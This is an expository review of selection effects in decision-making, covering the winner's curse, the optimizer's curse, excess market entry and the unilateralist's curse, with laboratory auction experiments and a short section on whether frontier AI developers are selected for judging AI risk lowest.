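# Overconfidence and Excess Entry: Evidence from Other Industries and Its Bearing on Frontier AI

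## What optimist selection claims

Optimist selection means that those with the most favourable estimates of a venture are the most likely to undertake it. In the standard example, a government offers the drilling rights to a tract of seabed, and several oil companies submit sealed bids. None of them knows how much oil lies below, so each asks its own experts for an estimate. Some estimates are far too high and others are too low. Companies with higher estimates usually bid more, so the tract tends to go to a company that has overestimated how much oil it holds.

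Suppose that the rights to a tract are worth $10 million, and that five firms estimate their value at $4, $7, $10, $12 and $17 million. The average estimate is right. To be careful, each firm bids only 70% of its estimate. The firm with the $17 million estimate still wins with a bid of $11.9 million and loses $1.9 million. No firm has to be optimistic by temperament for this to happen, and a different firm might well have the highest estimate on the next tract. The error is a selection bias, which arises when a group is chosen using noisy estimates, even if the estimates were unbiased before the choice.

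Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the problem in 1971, and a mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) later supported and extended their account. A winning bidder suffers what economists now call the winner's curse if it did not allow for the fact that winning implies a high estimate. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) distinguishes a severe form, in which the firm pays more than the tract is worth, from a milder one, in which the firm may still make money but less than it expected. In an example of the milder form, if the five firms had bid half of their estimates, the winner would have paid $8.5 million and made $1.5 million, having expected to make $8.5 million.

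The example depends on the tract having a common value, meaning that it is worth the same amount to every bidder but none of them knows that amount when bidding, as with a sealed jar of coins. High bids are a sign of error only to the extent that the bidders are estimating the same thing. When bidders differ in taste, as they might over a painting, the highest bidder may simply be the person who will enjoy it most.

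### The four links

To say that optimists are the ones who act, and that harm follows, is to make four claims at once:

1. Estimates of the same venture differ.
2. A higher estimate makes a person or firm more likely to bid or enter.
3. Those who win or enter do not correct for having been selected.
4. Someone bears a loss.

Bids for oil leases suggest how widely estimates of the same prospect can differ. Thaler reports that the Atlantic Richfield engineers found the highest bid on a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest bid from a serious competitor, and sometimes a hundred times. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. But bids are an imperfect record of estimates. Some companies bid low in the hope that nobody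 else will bid, which widens the spread even when companies agree about the oil.

The second link, between having a high estimate and going ahead, is almost built into the rules of an auction, since the highest bid wins. It is less secure outside auctions. One person starts a business because they lost a job, another because a relative offered the money. A company may be pessimistic about a market and enter it anyway because its costs are lower than anyone else's. Where money, skill or taste for risk decides who goes ahead, those who do need not have higher estimates than those who stay out.

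The third link concerns rationality. A bidder who understands the auction considers both what the tract seems to be worth and what it would be worth if every rival's estimate turned out to be lower. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the remedy, which auction theorists call bid shading. Rational bidders bid less than their first expectation of the value, to match what they should expect the item to be worth given that they have won it. If everyone does this, the winner's curse disappears. How well people do it is an empirical question, and the right amount of shading is hard to work out. Thaler notes that in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, a firm facing more rivals must bid more aggressively to beat them, but beating more rivals is also stronger evidence that its estimate was too high.

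People who enter a contest of skill need to make a similar correction. Their competitors also entered because they think they are good, so the field is stronger than the general population. The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo call the failure to allow for this "reference group neglect". An example is a good club chess player who enters an open tournament expecting to meet average club players.

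The fourth link concerns who bears the loss, which varies from case to case. An oil company that overpays for a lease loses its shareholders' money, and the government that sold the lease gains. When a new business fails, its founder and lenders lose. In other cases, one actor's decision affects everybody. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge the idea harmful and hold back, one judges it beneficial and proceeds, and all twenty live with the result. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, the step is taken too often, because the actor with the most favourable estimate decides. In their model, every actor wants what is best for all, and estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so the curse requires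 neither selfishness nor bias.

### Overconfidence, excess entry and misrepresentation

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. Overestimation is believing that one's own performance, or a venture's value, is higher than it is, as when a student thinks that five of ten quiz answers were correct when only three were. Overplacement is believing that one is better relative to others than one is, as when a student expects the top score in a class where half of the others did better. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half of the time.

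Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they did better. They suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, and more so when judging others. After an unexpectedly hard quiz, for example, a student guesses her own score too high and her classmates' scores even higher.

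This matters for the second link because the two errors may have different effects on who enters a market. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) let people choose between competing on an easy quiz and a hard one. Overplacement contributed most to the decision to enter. Overestimation, if it was related to entry at all, was associated with less of it. Showing that people overestimate their own performance is therefore not enough to predict that they will crowd into a market.

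Excess entry means more entrants than a market can support at a profit. If a town has enough customers for three profitable pharmacies and five open, excess entry is two. Researchers use different benchmarks, so a claim of excess entry needs to state which one it uses. Camerer and Lovallo ask whether the entrants as a group lose money, so a market can have many failures without having excess entry by their test. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, count each entrant whose skill falls short of what success in that market requires. By their measure, some excess entry is bound to occur wherever people judge their own skill imperfectly.

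Some forecasts are too favourable because of strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. A promoter who privately expects a railway to cost $2 billion but tells the government $1.2 billion has not misjudged the cost. But anyone who later compares the forecast with the bill will see the same gap that honest optimism, or selection among honest estimates, would have produced. Incentives can have a similar effect without any false statement. A manager who gets a bonus for launching a project, and will have moved on before the results come in, may launch it while privately expecting little from it.

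### Why frequent failure does not prove overconfidence

New businesses close at a high rate, but not every closure is a failure, so the closure rate can make founders look more overconfident than they were. Hogarth and Karelaia cite research in which about half of firms closed within four years, but their owners considered only about two-thirds of those firms unsuccessful, which makes the failure rate about one in three.

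Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, list three explanations for the high rate of business failure. The first is that a firm may enter a market while profits are unusually high and leave when they fall. It then appears in the statistics as a business that did not last, though its owners did well out of it.

Many businesses may also resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large payoff. A venture that costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of returning $20 million will fail nine times out of ten, but it earns its backers $1 million on average. Founders who know these odds and can bear the risk would be right to enter. A researcher who looked only at the failure rate could not tell them apart from founders who thought success was certain.

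The remaining explanation is that entrants make mistakes, of which overconfidence is only one kind. Entrants may fail to foresee how many others will enter, or they may foresee it correctly and wrongly believe that they will outdo the rest. Hogarth and Karelaia add that these mistakes need not be biased in either direction. If founders overestimate their skill as often as they underestimate it, some who overestimate it will enter and fail publicly, while some who underestimate it will stay out of markets where they would have succeeded. Because businesses that were never started go unrecorded, observers see only the first kind of error and conclude that founders are generally overconfident. Hogarth and Karelaia's model produces excess entry even when potential founders are underconfident on average.

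Stories about individual downfalls have a related problem. Collins observes in *Overconfidence* that the people who tell them have rarely assessed anyone's confidence beforehand. They know that a merger went badly and infer the executive's state of mind from the result. To show overconfidence, a researcher needs a record of what people believed when they made the decision and a way to establish what they should have believed.

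### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. If the developers that go ahead are the ones that judge the danger lowest, their judgement is a poor guide to the danger, and people who had no say in the decision share the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that such selection occurred in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people who really understood the threat from superintelligence did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had convinced themselves that all would be well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise a similar worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* without assuming self-deception. They argue that even actors who try to behave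 responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe from a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, harms the winner and the losers of the race alike. None of this establishes that the developers do judge the danger lowest, and Yudkowsky and Soares quote heads of AI companies who publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

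### Which evidence bears on which link

No single body of evidence tests all four links. Probability theory comes first because it gives the amount of overestimation to expect when selection operates on unbiased estimates. Only overestimation beyond that amount can point to bias. Laboratory auctions then show whether people make the correction that, according to the third link, they fail to make. In these auctions, the experimenter knows what the item is worth, and the bidders have no one to mislead. Market entry experiments test the second link by letting people choose whether to compete.

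Most participants in such experiments are students playing for small sums. Oil companies bid millions, employ specialists and bid repeatedly, so they have the means and the motive to learn, and drilling eventually reveals what a tract held. Business founders, unlike bidders, rarely compete for a single object of common value, and researchers have surveyed many of them about their chances before the outcome was known. Large infrastructure projects leave a record of forecast and actual costs, but their promoters have strong reasons to understate costs, so overestimation is hardest to separate from strategic misrepresentation in these projects. In drug development, much of the selection happens inside one company, which picks the candidates that look best in early trials and then learns from larger trials how good they were.

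For AI, the evidence has to start with what developers believe about the danger and how their beliefs compare with those of people who could have built such systems but chose not to.

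## How selection produces over-optimism without bias

Even when estimates are right on average, the people who act tend to have estimates that are too high. How much too high depends on how estimates lead to action. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate wins. In an open market, everyone whose estimate exceeds some minimum enters. Where one actor can impose a result on all the others, a single mistaken estimate is enough to bring that result about.

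### The highest of several estimates

Suppose n bidders each estimate the value of an item worth V, and their errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e. If V = 100 and e = 30, every estimate lies between 70 and 130, and each bidder is right on average.

To find the average of the highest estimate, put the range on a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The chance that any one estimate lies below a point u on this scale is u. The highest estimate lies below u only if all n of them do, and the chance of that is uⁿ. It follows that the highest estimate has an average position of n/(n + 1). Put less formally, n random points cut a line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest point. Since the range starts at V − e and is 2e wide, the expected highest estimate is

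V − e + 2e × n/(n + 1) = V + e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

In the example, this gives 110 with two bidders, 118 with four and 124 with nine. Each extra bidder raises the figure by less, because the highest estimate can never exceed 130. Doubling the size of the errors, however, doubles the overestimate.

If four bidders bid their estimates, the winner pays 118 on average for something worth 100. A careful bidder asks what the item is worth if her estimate is the highest of the four. For laboratory auctions of this design, Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, give the amount she should deduct from her estimate as e(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 18 here. If her estimate is 125, she should treat the item as worth 107. A bidder whose estimate is 90 should make the same deduction. The result, 72, is further from the true value, but this costs him nothing because the deduction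 only matters if he wins. Against eight rivals, the deduction rises to 24.

The same arithmetic applies to one person who compares several options and picks the one that looks best. That option tends to turn out worse than estimated, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They assumed options of equal true value and normally distributed errors. The average shortfall is then 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

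*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not require a bell curve or equal options. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. But its true value cannot be higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which is zero on average.

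Disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate then tends to be the best one. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that it shrinks more slowly than they had first calculated. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The effect nearly vanishes only when the spacing reaches about three standard deviations.

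A person can therefore be too hopeful about a venture before competing with anyone. A founder who weighs five business ideas and starts the one she rates highest tends to pick one she has overestimated. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to choose actions whose chances of success they overestimate. The same mechanism leads a disproportionate number of them to believe that they will outperform others. Both patterns look like overconfidence, but in his model they arise without errors in reasoning.

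### Everyone above a threshold

Most markets admit more than just the most hopeful person. Suppose a venture would lose $1 million for anyone who tried it, and everyone who estimates its value above zero enters. Suppose also that the errors in people's estimates are normally distributed and average zero, with a standard deviation of $1 million. People then enter only if they overestimate the venture's value by more than $1 million. About 16% of people do, and they overestimate it by about $1.5 million on average. These entrants therefore expect to gain about $500,000 on average, but each loses $1 million.

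The other 84% stay out, and they underestimate the venture by 0.29 on average. Weighted by group size, the two errors cancel exactly, so the population is unbiased. But a researcher who studies only the entrants will find that nearly everything they believed about the venture was too optimistic.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, worked out a general version of this model for public projects. They were answering Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, who had argued that honest errors in forecasts would scatter around zero. In their model, each project has a true payoff, which becomes visible only if someone builds it, and a forecast that mixes the true payoff with noise. A higher forecast makes approval more likely but need not settle the matter, so there is room for politics and chance. The forecasts are right on average across all the proposed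 projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau derive four propositions:

1. Among the projects that go ahead, forecast payoffs are too high on average.
2. A stricter threshold for approval makes this overestimation larger.
3. If the noise simply adds to the true payoff, the overestimation is smaller for projects that turn out better.
4. If better projects tend to get higher forecasts, approved projects have higher payoffs on average than the whole pool, and a stricter threshold increases the advantage.

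A stricter approval threshold can improve the approved projects and still widen the gap between forecast and result. Suppose true payoffs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasts add errors of the same size. If a ministry approves every proposal with a forecast above 0, half go ahead, with an average forecast of 1.13 and an average payoff of 0.56. If it raises the threshold to 1, only 24% go ahead, with an average forecast of 1.83 and an average payoff of 0.92. The forecasts are useful despite the larger gap, since projects picked at random would have an average payoff of zero.

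If selection causes the over-optimism, overestimation should be greatest for the chosen projects with the lowest true payoffs. A poor project is more likely than an excellent one to need a forecast that is too high by chance in order to be chosen. Researchers can test for this pattern using completed projects alone. But promoters who exaggerate most about their weakest projects would produce the same pattern, so finding it would not rule out misrepresentation.

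Two of these results need stronger conditions than Eliasson and Fosgerau state. For approved projects to disappoint, forecasts must be right on average for good projects and for bad ones separately, not just across the whole pool. A cautious forecaster who pulls every estimate towards the average can be right on average across the pool and cause no disappointment.

The claim about stricter thresholds can also fail, because a higher threshold changes which projects pass. Suppose that 99 of every 100 projects are worth nothing, one is worth 100, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, approved projects fall short of their forecasts by about 1.4 on average. With a threshold of 10, only the project worth 100 passes, and its forecast is right on average. The claim holds when projects differ less, as in the ministry's case. Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation on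 Swedish transport projects produced large errors from selection alone.

### Failure among the underconfident

Hogarth and Karelaia apply the same logic to people's judgement of their own skill. In their model, a business succeeds if its founder's skill exceeds what the market requires. Potential founders do not know their true skill, but they have an impression that is correlated with it. A successful founder earns the amount by which her skill exceeds the requirement, minus the cost of entry, and an unsuccessful one loses that cost. People enter if their impression is high enough to make the expected payoff positive.

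The researchers simulated 50,000 populations of 100 potential founders for each set of conditions. The table gives some of their results for a correlation of 0.5 between impression and true skill. In the easy market, 69% of the population have the skill to succeed, and in the hard market 16% do. Errors are in standard deviations of skill, and a minus sign means people underrate themselves.

| Market | Average error in the population | Share who enter | Share of entrants who fail | Average error among entrants |
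|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.9 | 45.6% | 15.3% | −0.5 |
| Easy | 0 | 78.5% | 23.5% | +0.2 |
| Easy | +0.9 | 95.4% | 28.8% | +1.0 |
| Hard | −0.9 | 0.1% | 22.4% | +0.8 |
| Hard | 0 | 1.4% | 37.6% | +1.3 |
| Hard | +0.9 | 9.5% | 55.1% | +1.8 |

In the easy market with an underconfident population, even the people who enter underrate themselves on average, and 15% of them still fail. In the hard market, when the population underrates itself by 0.9, the very few who enter overrate themselves by 0.8. A researcher who surveyed businesses in that market would find overconfident founders, even though the population they came from is underconfident.

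Hogarth and Karelaia call these failures excess entry, but entrants in the unbiased population make money as a group, because each person enters only when entry is profitable on average. There is therefore no excess entry here if the term means that entrants lose money as a group. These entrants also discount their impressions of their own skill. In the hard market, people enter only if their impression is at least 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and at that level they expect their true skill to be 1.1, just above the requirement of 1. The last column compares true skill with the raw impressions rather than these discounted estimates, so it overstates how wrong the entrants' beliefs are.

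The model also gives reason to doubt that society gains from overconfident founders. In the easy market, 56% of those who stay out of the underconfident population would have succeeded, compared with 27% in the overconfident population, but the failure rate among entrants is nearly twice as high in the overconfident population. Better judgement reduces both errors. When the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in an unbiased population, the failure rate falls from 24% to 4%, and the share of missed successes falls from 42% to 34%.

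### One actor is enough

The problem is worse in the unilateralist's curse, where any one actor can decide for everyone. The earlier numbers still apply, but the −1 now represents harm to the world. Each actor goes ahead if their own estimate is positive.

A lone actor has an 84% chance of holding back. If there are n actors with independent errors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 16% for one actor, 58% for five, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. In the notation of Bostrom and colleagues, this probability is 1 − F(−V)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that an actor's error is below x. It rises because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong, not because any actor becomes more reckless.

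When any member of a group can act alone, the group rarely misses a good initiative. If the true value were +1, all five actors would hold back only about once in ten thousand cases. When every member has a veto, the group instead blocks too many good initiatives. An initiative worth +1 that needs the consent of all five would fail 58% of the time, because one mistaken pessimist can block it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example, though some vetoes reflect a country's own interests rather than its view of the common good.

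Their clearest historical case is the European rabbit in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The decision rule causes the damage, and other rules would make far better use of the same estimates. If the five actors with a 58% chance of disaster took a majority vote, they would go ahead only 3% of the time. If they acted on the average of their estimates, they would go ahead about 1% of the time. As the group grows, the average becomes more accurate, while the highest estimate becomes less accurate.

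### The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less likely to act, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest that the actors could share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, or that each could demand stronger evidence in proportion to the number of others who could act. The actors could also keep their own opinions but let a law, a vote or an agreed person decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines.

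A vote limited to those able to carry out an initiative may leave out people who could have acquired the ability but never tried because they judged the initiative harmful. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving them out tilts the vote towards those who favoured the initiative from the start. A majority in favour among actors who chose to become capable is therefore weaker evidence for the initiative than a majority among everyone who could have made that choice.

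One objection is that people who ignored their peers have done the world a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Their paper suggests that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Bostrom and colleagues can still claim that the curse is one force among several, but their argument no longer implies that people in general act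 alone too often.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but questions how often it matters. He doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, because countries already negotiate about such things. He also argues that many institutions make good use of individual error. A researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will follow. An entrepreneur with an unpopular idea will probably fail, but the economy benefits from people who try.

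In these examples, unlike that of the rabbits, a barrier stands between the hopeful decision and the harm. Advancing a molecule, for instance, does not put it in a patient's body. Armstrong's exceptions are cases where such a barrier is weak or missing. The first is rare catastrophes, which institutions get little practice at preventing. He cites experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, which researchers defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary research. The other two are poorly regulated activities, such as the sale of leaded gasoline in the 1920s, and new technologies that spread before regulators can respond. He regards future AI as all three at once. He keeps the model but limits it to decisions that nobody can easily check or reverse.

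### Independent errors and silent rivals

All of the numbers so far depend on errors being independent. In practice, rival oil companies may study the same seismic data, and rival founders may read the same market report. An error that everybody shares moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change which estimate is highest. If half of the error variance in the bell-curve example is shared, the highest of four estimates is too high by 0.73 standard deviations instead of 1.03. If all of it is shared, the overestimate from selection disappears. So does the effect of having more actors in the unilateralist's curse, since ten actors who always agree go ahead as often as one. However, shared errors can make everyone wrong together, and neither voting nor averaging will correct them.

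The unilateralist's curse also assumes that actors learn nothing from the inaction of others. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a later LessWrong forum post, drops this assumption. Several scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others follow their impressions, their silence means they all judged the paper harmful. With five scientists, one with a favourable impression should then put the chance that publication is good at under 4% and stay silent.

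But if every scientist reasons this way, silence is no longer informative, and a favourable impression is once again a reason to publish. They can escape this circle by publishing only some of the time when their impression is favourable. In a group of fifteen, each should do so about 15% of the time. Without communicating, they would then still publish a harmful paper in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone followed their impressions. A majority vote would approve it less than 2% of the time.

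Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar prescription in a model where estimates vary continuously. If the values of possible initiatives follow a bell curve around zero, and the errors in estimating them have the same spread, a lone actor should proceed on any positive estimate. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four. They doubt that many people could do this calculation, because people rarely have exact numbers for the values and may not know about the other actors.

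### How correction removes the loss

A person choosing among options can avoid disappointment by treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with what was known beforehand. In the ministry's case, where true payoffs and forecast errors vary equally, the right correction is to halve every forecast. This lowers the average forecast for projects originally forecast above 0 from 1.13 to 0.56, which equals their average true payoff. The ranking of projects doesn't change. The method's weakness, as Ben-Haim notes, is that someone has to supply the probabilities. A ministry that has built a hundred roads can use its records to estimate how much road payoffs vary and how far its forecasts miss, but the backers of the first project of its kind have no such records.

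In the auction, a deduction of 18 lets the average winner with three rivals break even. Rational bidders bid lower still, because they want to make a profit. Kagel and Levin show that in the uniform case they bid approximately their estimate minus e. With e = 30, the highest of four estimates averages 118, the winning bid averages 88, and the winner makes 12. With nine bidders, the winning bid averages 94, and the winner makes 6. The total deduction stays at 30 because the two opposing effects of extra rivals that Thaler described cancel out in this case. The highest estimate still wins and is still too high by the same amount, but the winner no longer loses money.

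This remedy depends on bidders knowing how wrong they could be. Suppose they all believe their estimates are accurate to within 15, when they are really accurate only to within 30, and so deduct only 15. The winner then loses 3 on average in an auction with four bidders and 9 in an auction with nine. Overprecision alone is enough to bring back the winner's curse, even though these bidders have no tendency to overestimate what they are bidding for.

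## Laboratory auctions of items of unknown value

An oil company that loses money on a lease may have ignored the winner's curse, but it may also have had bad luck or faced more rivals than it expected. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter knows the item's value and each bidder's information, and so can compare each bid with what the bidder should have bid.

### Jars worth eight dollars

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to 419 MBA students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. One held 800 pennies, for example, and another held 400 small paper clips that counted as two cents each. Students wrote down an estimate and a bid for each jar, and the closest estimate won $2. Bidding groups ranged from 4 to 26 people. Students knew the size of their group but learned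 none of the results until the end.

The estimates averaged $5.13, so the students underestimated the value on average. They also tended to bid below their estimates, and the researchers' regression implies an average bid of about $3.70. Yet the winning bid averaged $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01. Students who were less sure of their estimates barely lowered their bids, and bids did not depend on the number of rivals. The average winning bid therefore rose with group size, by about 18 cents for each extra bidder.

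Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that a handful of grossly inflated bids strongly influenced these results. They calculated the average winning bid over every group they could have drawn from a class. In a class of 40 with groups of 20, a single absurd bid would win in half of those groups. The students also had no chance to learn from a loss, so some of the overbidding may reflect confusion that a few rounds of practice would clear up.

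### Auctions with feedback

Kagel and Levin let people bid repeatedly and see the results. Their design works as follows, with figures from a later version that Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006) used in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*:

1. The experimenter draws the item's value at random from a known range, such as $50 to $950, and keeps it secret.
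2. Each bidder receives a private signal, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within $15 of the value. Everyone knows about the $15.
3. Bidders submit sealed bids. The highest bidder pays her bid and receives the item's value, and the others neither gain nor lose.
4. The experimenter shows everyone the bids, the signals, the true value and the winner's profit.
5. The winner's profit or loss goes into her cash balance, which starts at $10 or so. Anyone whose balance runs out is bankrupt and must stop bidding. Spare participants fill the gap, so that the number of bidders stays the same.

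With six bidders, the formula from the previous section gives a break-even deduction of $10.71 from the signal, and a rational bidder deducts about $15. A bidder who deducts $15 cannot lose money, because the item is always worth at least the signal minus $15. In Kagel and Levin's sessions, the experimenters calculated this lowest possible value for each bidder, so participants could see a bid that was both safe and close to the best one.

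Few of the beginners used it. In the first nine auctions of eleven sessions, after two or three practice rounds, winners lost $2.57 on average, while rational bidders would have made $1.90. Winners made a profit in only 17% of the auctions, and about 41% of the participants eventually went bankrupt. Of all bids, including the losing ones, 59% were too high for someone with the highest signal to break even on average, so a few wild bids cannot explain the losses.

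The table compares these beginners with people who had taken part in at least one earlier session. The margin of error in the signals varied, so each profit is best compared with the prediction beside it.

| Bidders | Average profit | Predicted profit if rational | Winning bids too high to break even | Auctions won by the highest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% | 60% |
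| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% | 75% |
| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% | 63% |

In 40% of the beginners' auctions, someone with a lower signal won by bidding more aggressively than the bidder with the highest signal. These auctions therefore selected for aggressive bidding as well as for high estimates.

### Bidding higher against more rivals

Experienced bidders made money in small groups and roughly broke even or lost money in large ones. Rational bidders would have earned only $2.66 less per auction in the larger groups. Actual profits fell by $4.86 because participants raised their bids when they faced more rivals.

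In this design, participants had no good reason to bid higher against more rivals. The two opposing effects of extra rivals roughly cancel out, so a rational bidder deducts about the same amount in a group of seven as in a group of four. A bidder who personally values a painting at $100 should bid closer to $100 when more people want it. A participant who does the same with an item of common value is treating her signal as if it were the item's value. Kagel and Levin therefore regard higher bids against more rivals as the mark of the winner's curse. They found a related error in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Participants in those auctions should have lowered their bids as rivals were added, but they did not change them.

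They also tested for the error by announcing the lowest signal to everyone. A rational bidder bids cautiously because her own signal may be the highest. This makes everyone except the person with the highest signal too cautious, so the announcement tends to be good news and should raise bids. But a winner who has overestimated the item learns from a low signal that it is probably worth less than she thought. In small groups, the seller's revenue rose, but by only 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups, it fell by $1.79 per auction, when the theory predicted a rise of $1.78.

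Bidders in small groups had evidently learned to bid lower without learning why it worked. Suppose signals are accurate to within $30 and a bidder has found by trial and error that bidding $20 below her signal works. When she wins with the highest signal, she makes an average of $2 against three rivals but loses an average of $2.50 against six. Knowing the name of the problem may not help much. Casari and colleagues recall an MBA student who asked on arrival whether this was the winner's curse experiment and went bankrupt in the fifth auction.

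### Construction executives

Students might not represent people who bid for a living. For *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) recruited five executives from local construction companies, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. To make the task familiar, the researchers had participants compete to supply an item of unknown cost, as contractors do. The lowest bid won, so the danger was underestimating the cost.

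In groups of four, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction and the students lost $0.37, while rational bidders would have made more than $5. With only 24 auctions, bad luck could explain the executives' loss, but it can't easily explain why they fell more than $6 short of the rational prediction. Two-thirds of their winning bids were too low to break even on average. When two experienced students joined to make a group of seven, the executives raised their bids slightly, which was the right response but too small, and losses grew.

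The executives seemed to take the task seriously. One asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" The question hints at one reason such people can prosper in their own industry, where bids differ partly because contractors' costs differ. A low bid is therefore a weaker sign of error than it was in the laboratory. Contractors can also renegotiate some bad contracts, although people in the industry told the researchers that large losses on single projects do happen. Dyer and colleagues believe that the executives had learned rules of thumb that worked only in their own market. Five executives are too few to settle the matter, but if this is right, the winner's curse should be strongest in new markets and in markets where the bidders change often or take part only occasionally.

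### Could participants afford to be reckless?

The economists Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that participants could not lose more than their cash balance. Someone with $1 left could gain much from a reckless bid and lose only $1. Kagel and Levin replied that 48 of their 50 bidders always had enough cash to make such bids unprofitable. The incentive to bid recklessly should also be greater in small groups, where an aggressive bid is more likely to win, yet participants overbid more in large groups.

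Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, largely removed the problem of bankruptcy. Their buyers could earn money in a second auction run alongside the first, and they agreed to work off any remaining losses at $10 an hour, which one of them did. In other sessions, participants sold items they already owned, so the winner could sell an item for less than it was worth but could not go bankrupt. Winners still lost money in just over half of the 129 auctions. The buyers improved with practice, losing money in 16 of their first 20 auctions and in 6 of the remaining 17.

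Attitudes to risk do not explain the error either. In *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, Holt and Sherman (2000) designed an auction in which these attitudes should not affect rational bids, and participants still suffered from the winner's curse.

### Learning and leaving

Results can improve between sessions because people learn or because the worst bidders stop coming. To separate the two, Casari and colleagues invited 251 participants, most of them undergraduates, to two sessions about a week apart. Winners lost $2.47 per auction in the first week and made $0.75 in the second. But 37% of the participants went bankrupt in the first week, and only 61% of those returned.

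The researchers randomly varied the payment for returning for a second session. When most of the money depended on returning, 96% did, so the second session contained nearly the same people as the first. When the incentive was weaker, many stayed away, and those who came back seemed to have learned far more between sessions. From this difference, Casari and colleagues estimate that the absence of weaker bidders accounts for a little over 60% of the apparent learning among women, and perhaps 75% or more among men.

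Participants did learn within the first session, but this was hard to see because many went bankrupt before they could improve. The researchers had also varied how much cash participants received, and only 20% of those with the most cash went bankrupt, compared with 46% under the usual conditions. In the better-funded group, women with middling test scores who studied neither business nor economics initially bid only $3.90 below their signals. By the thirtieth auction, they bid about $10 below, close to the break-even amount. Women bid much worse than men at first, but the difference was gone by the second week. Business and economics students overbid more than others in both weeks.

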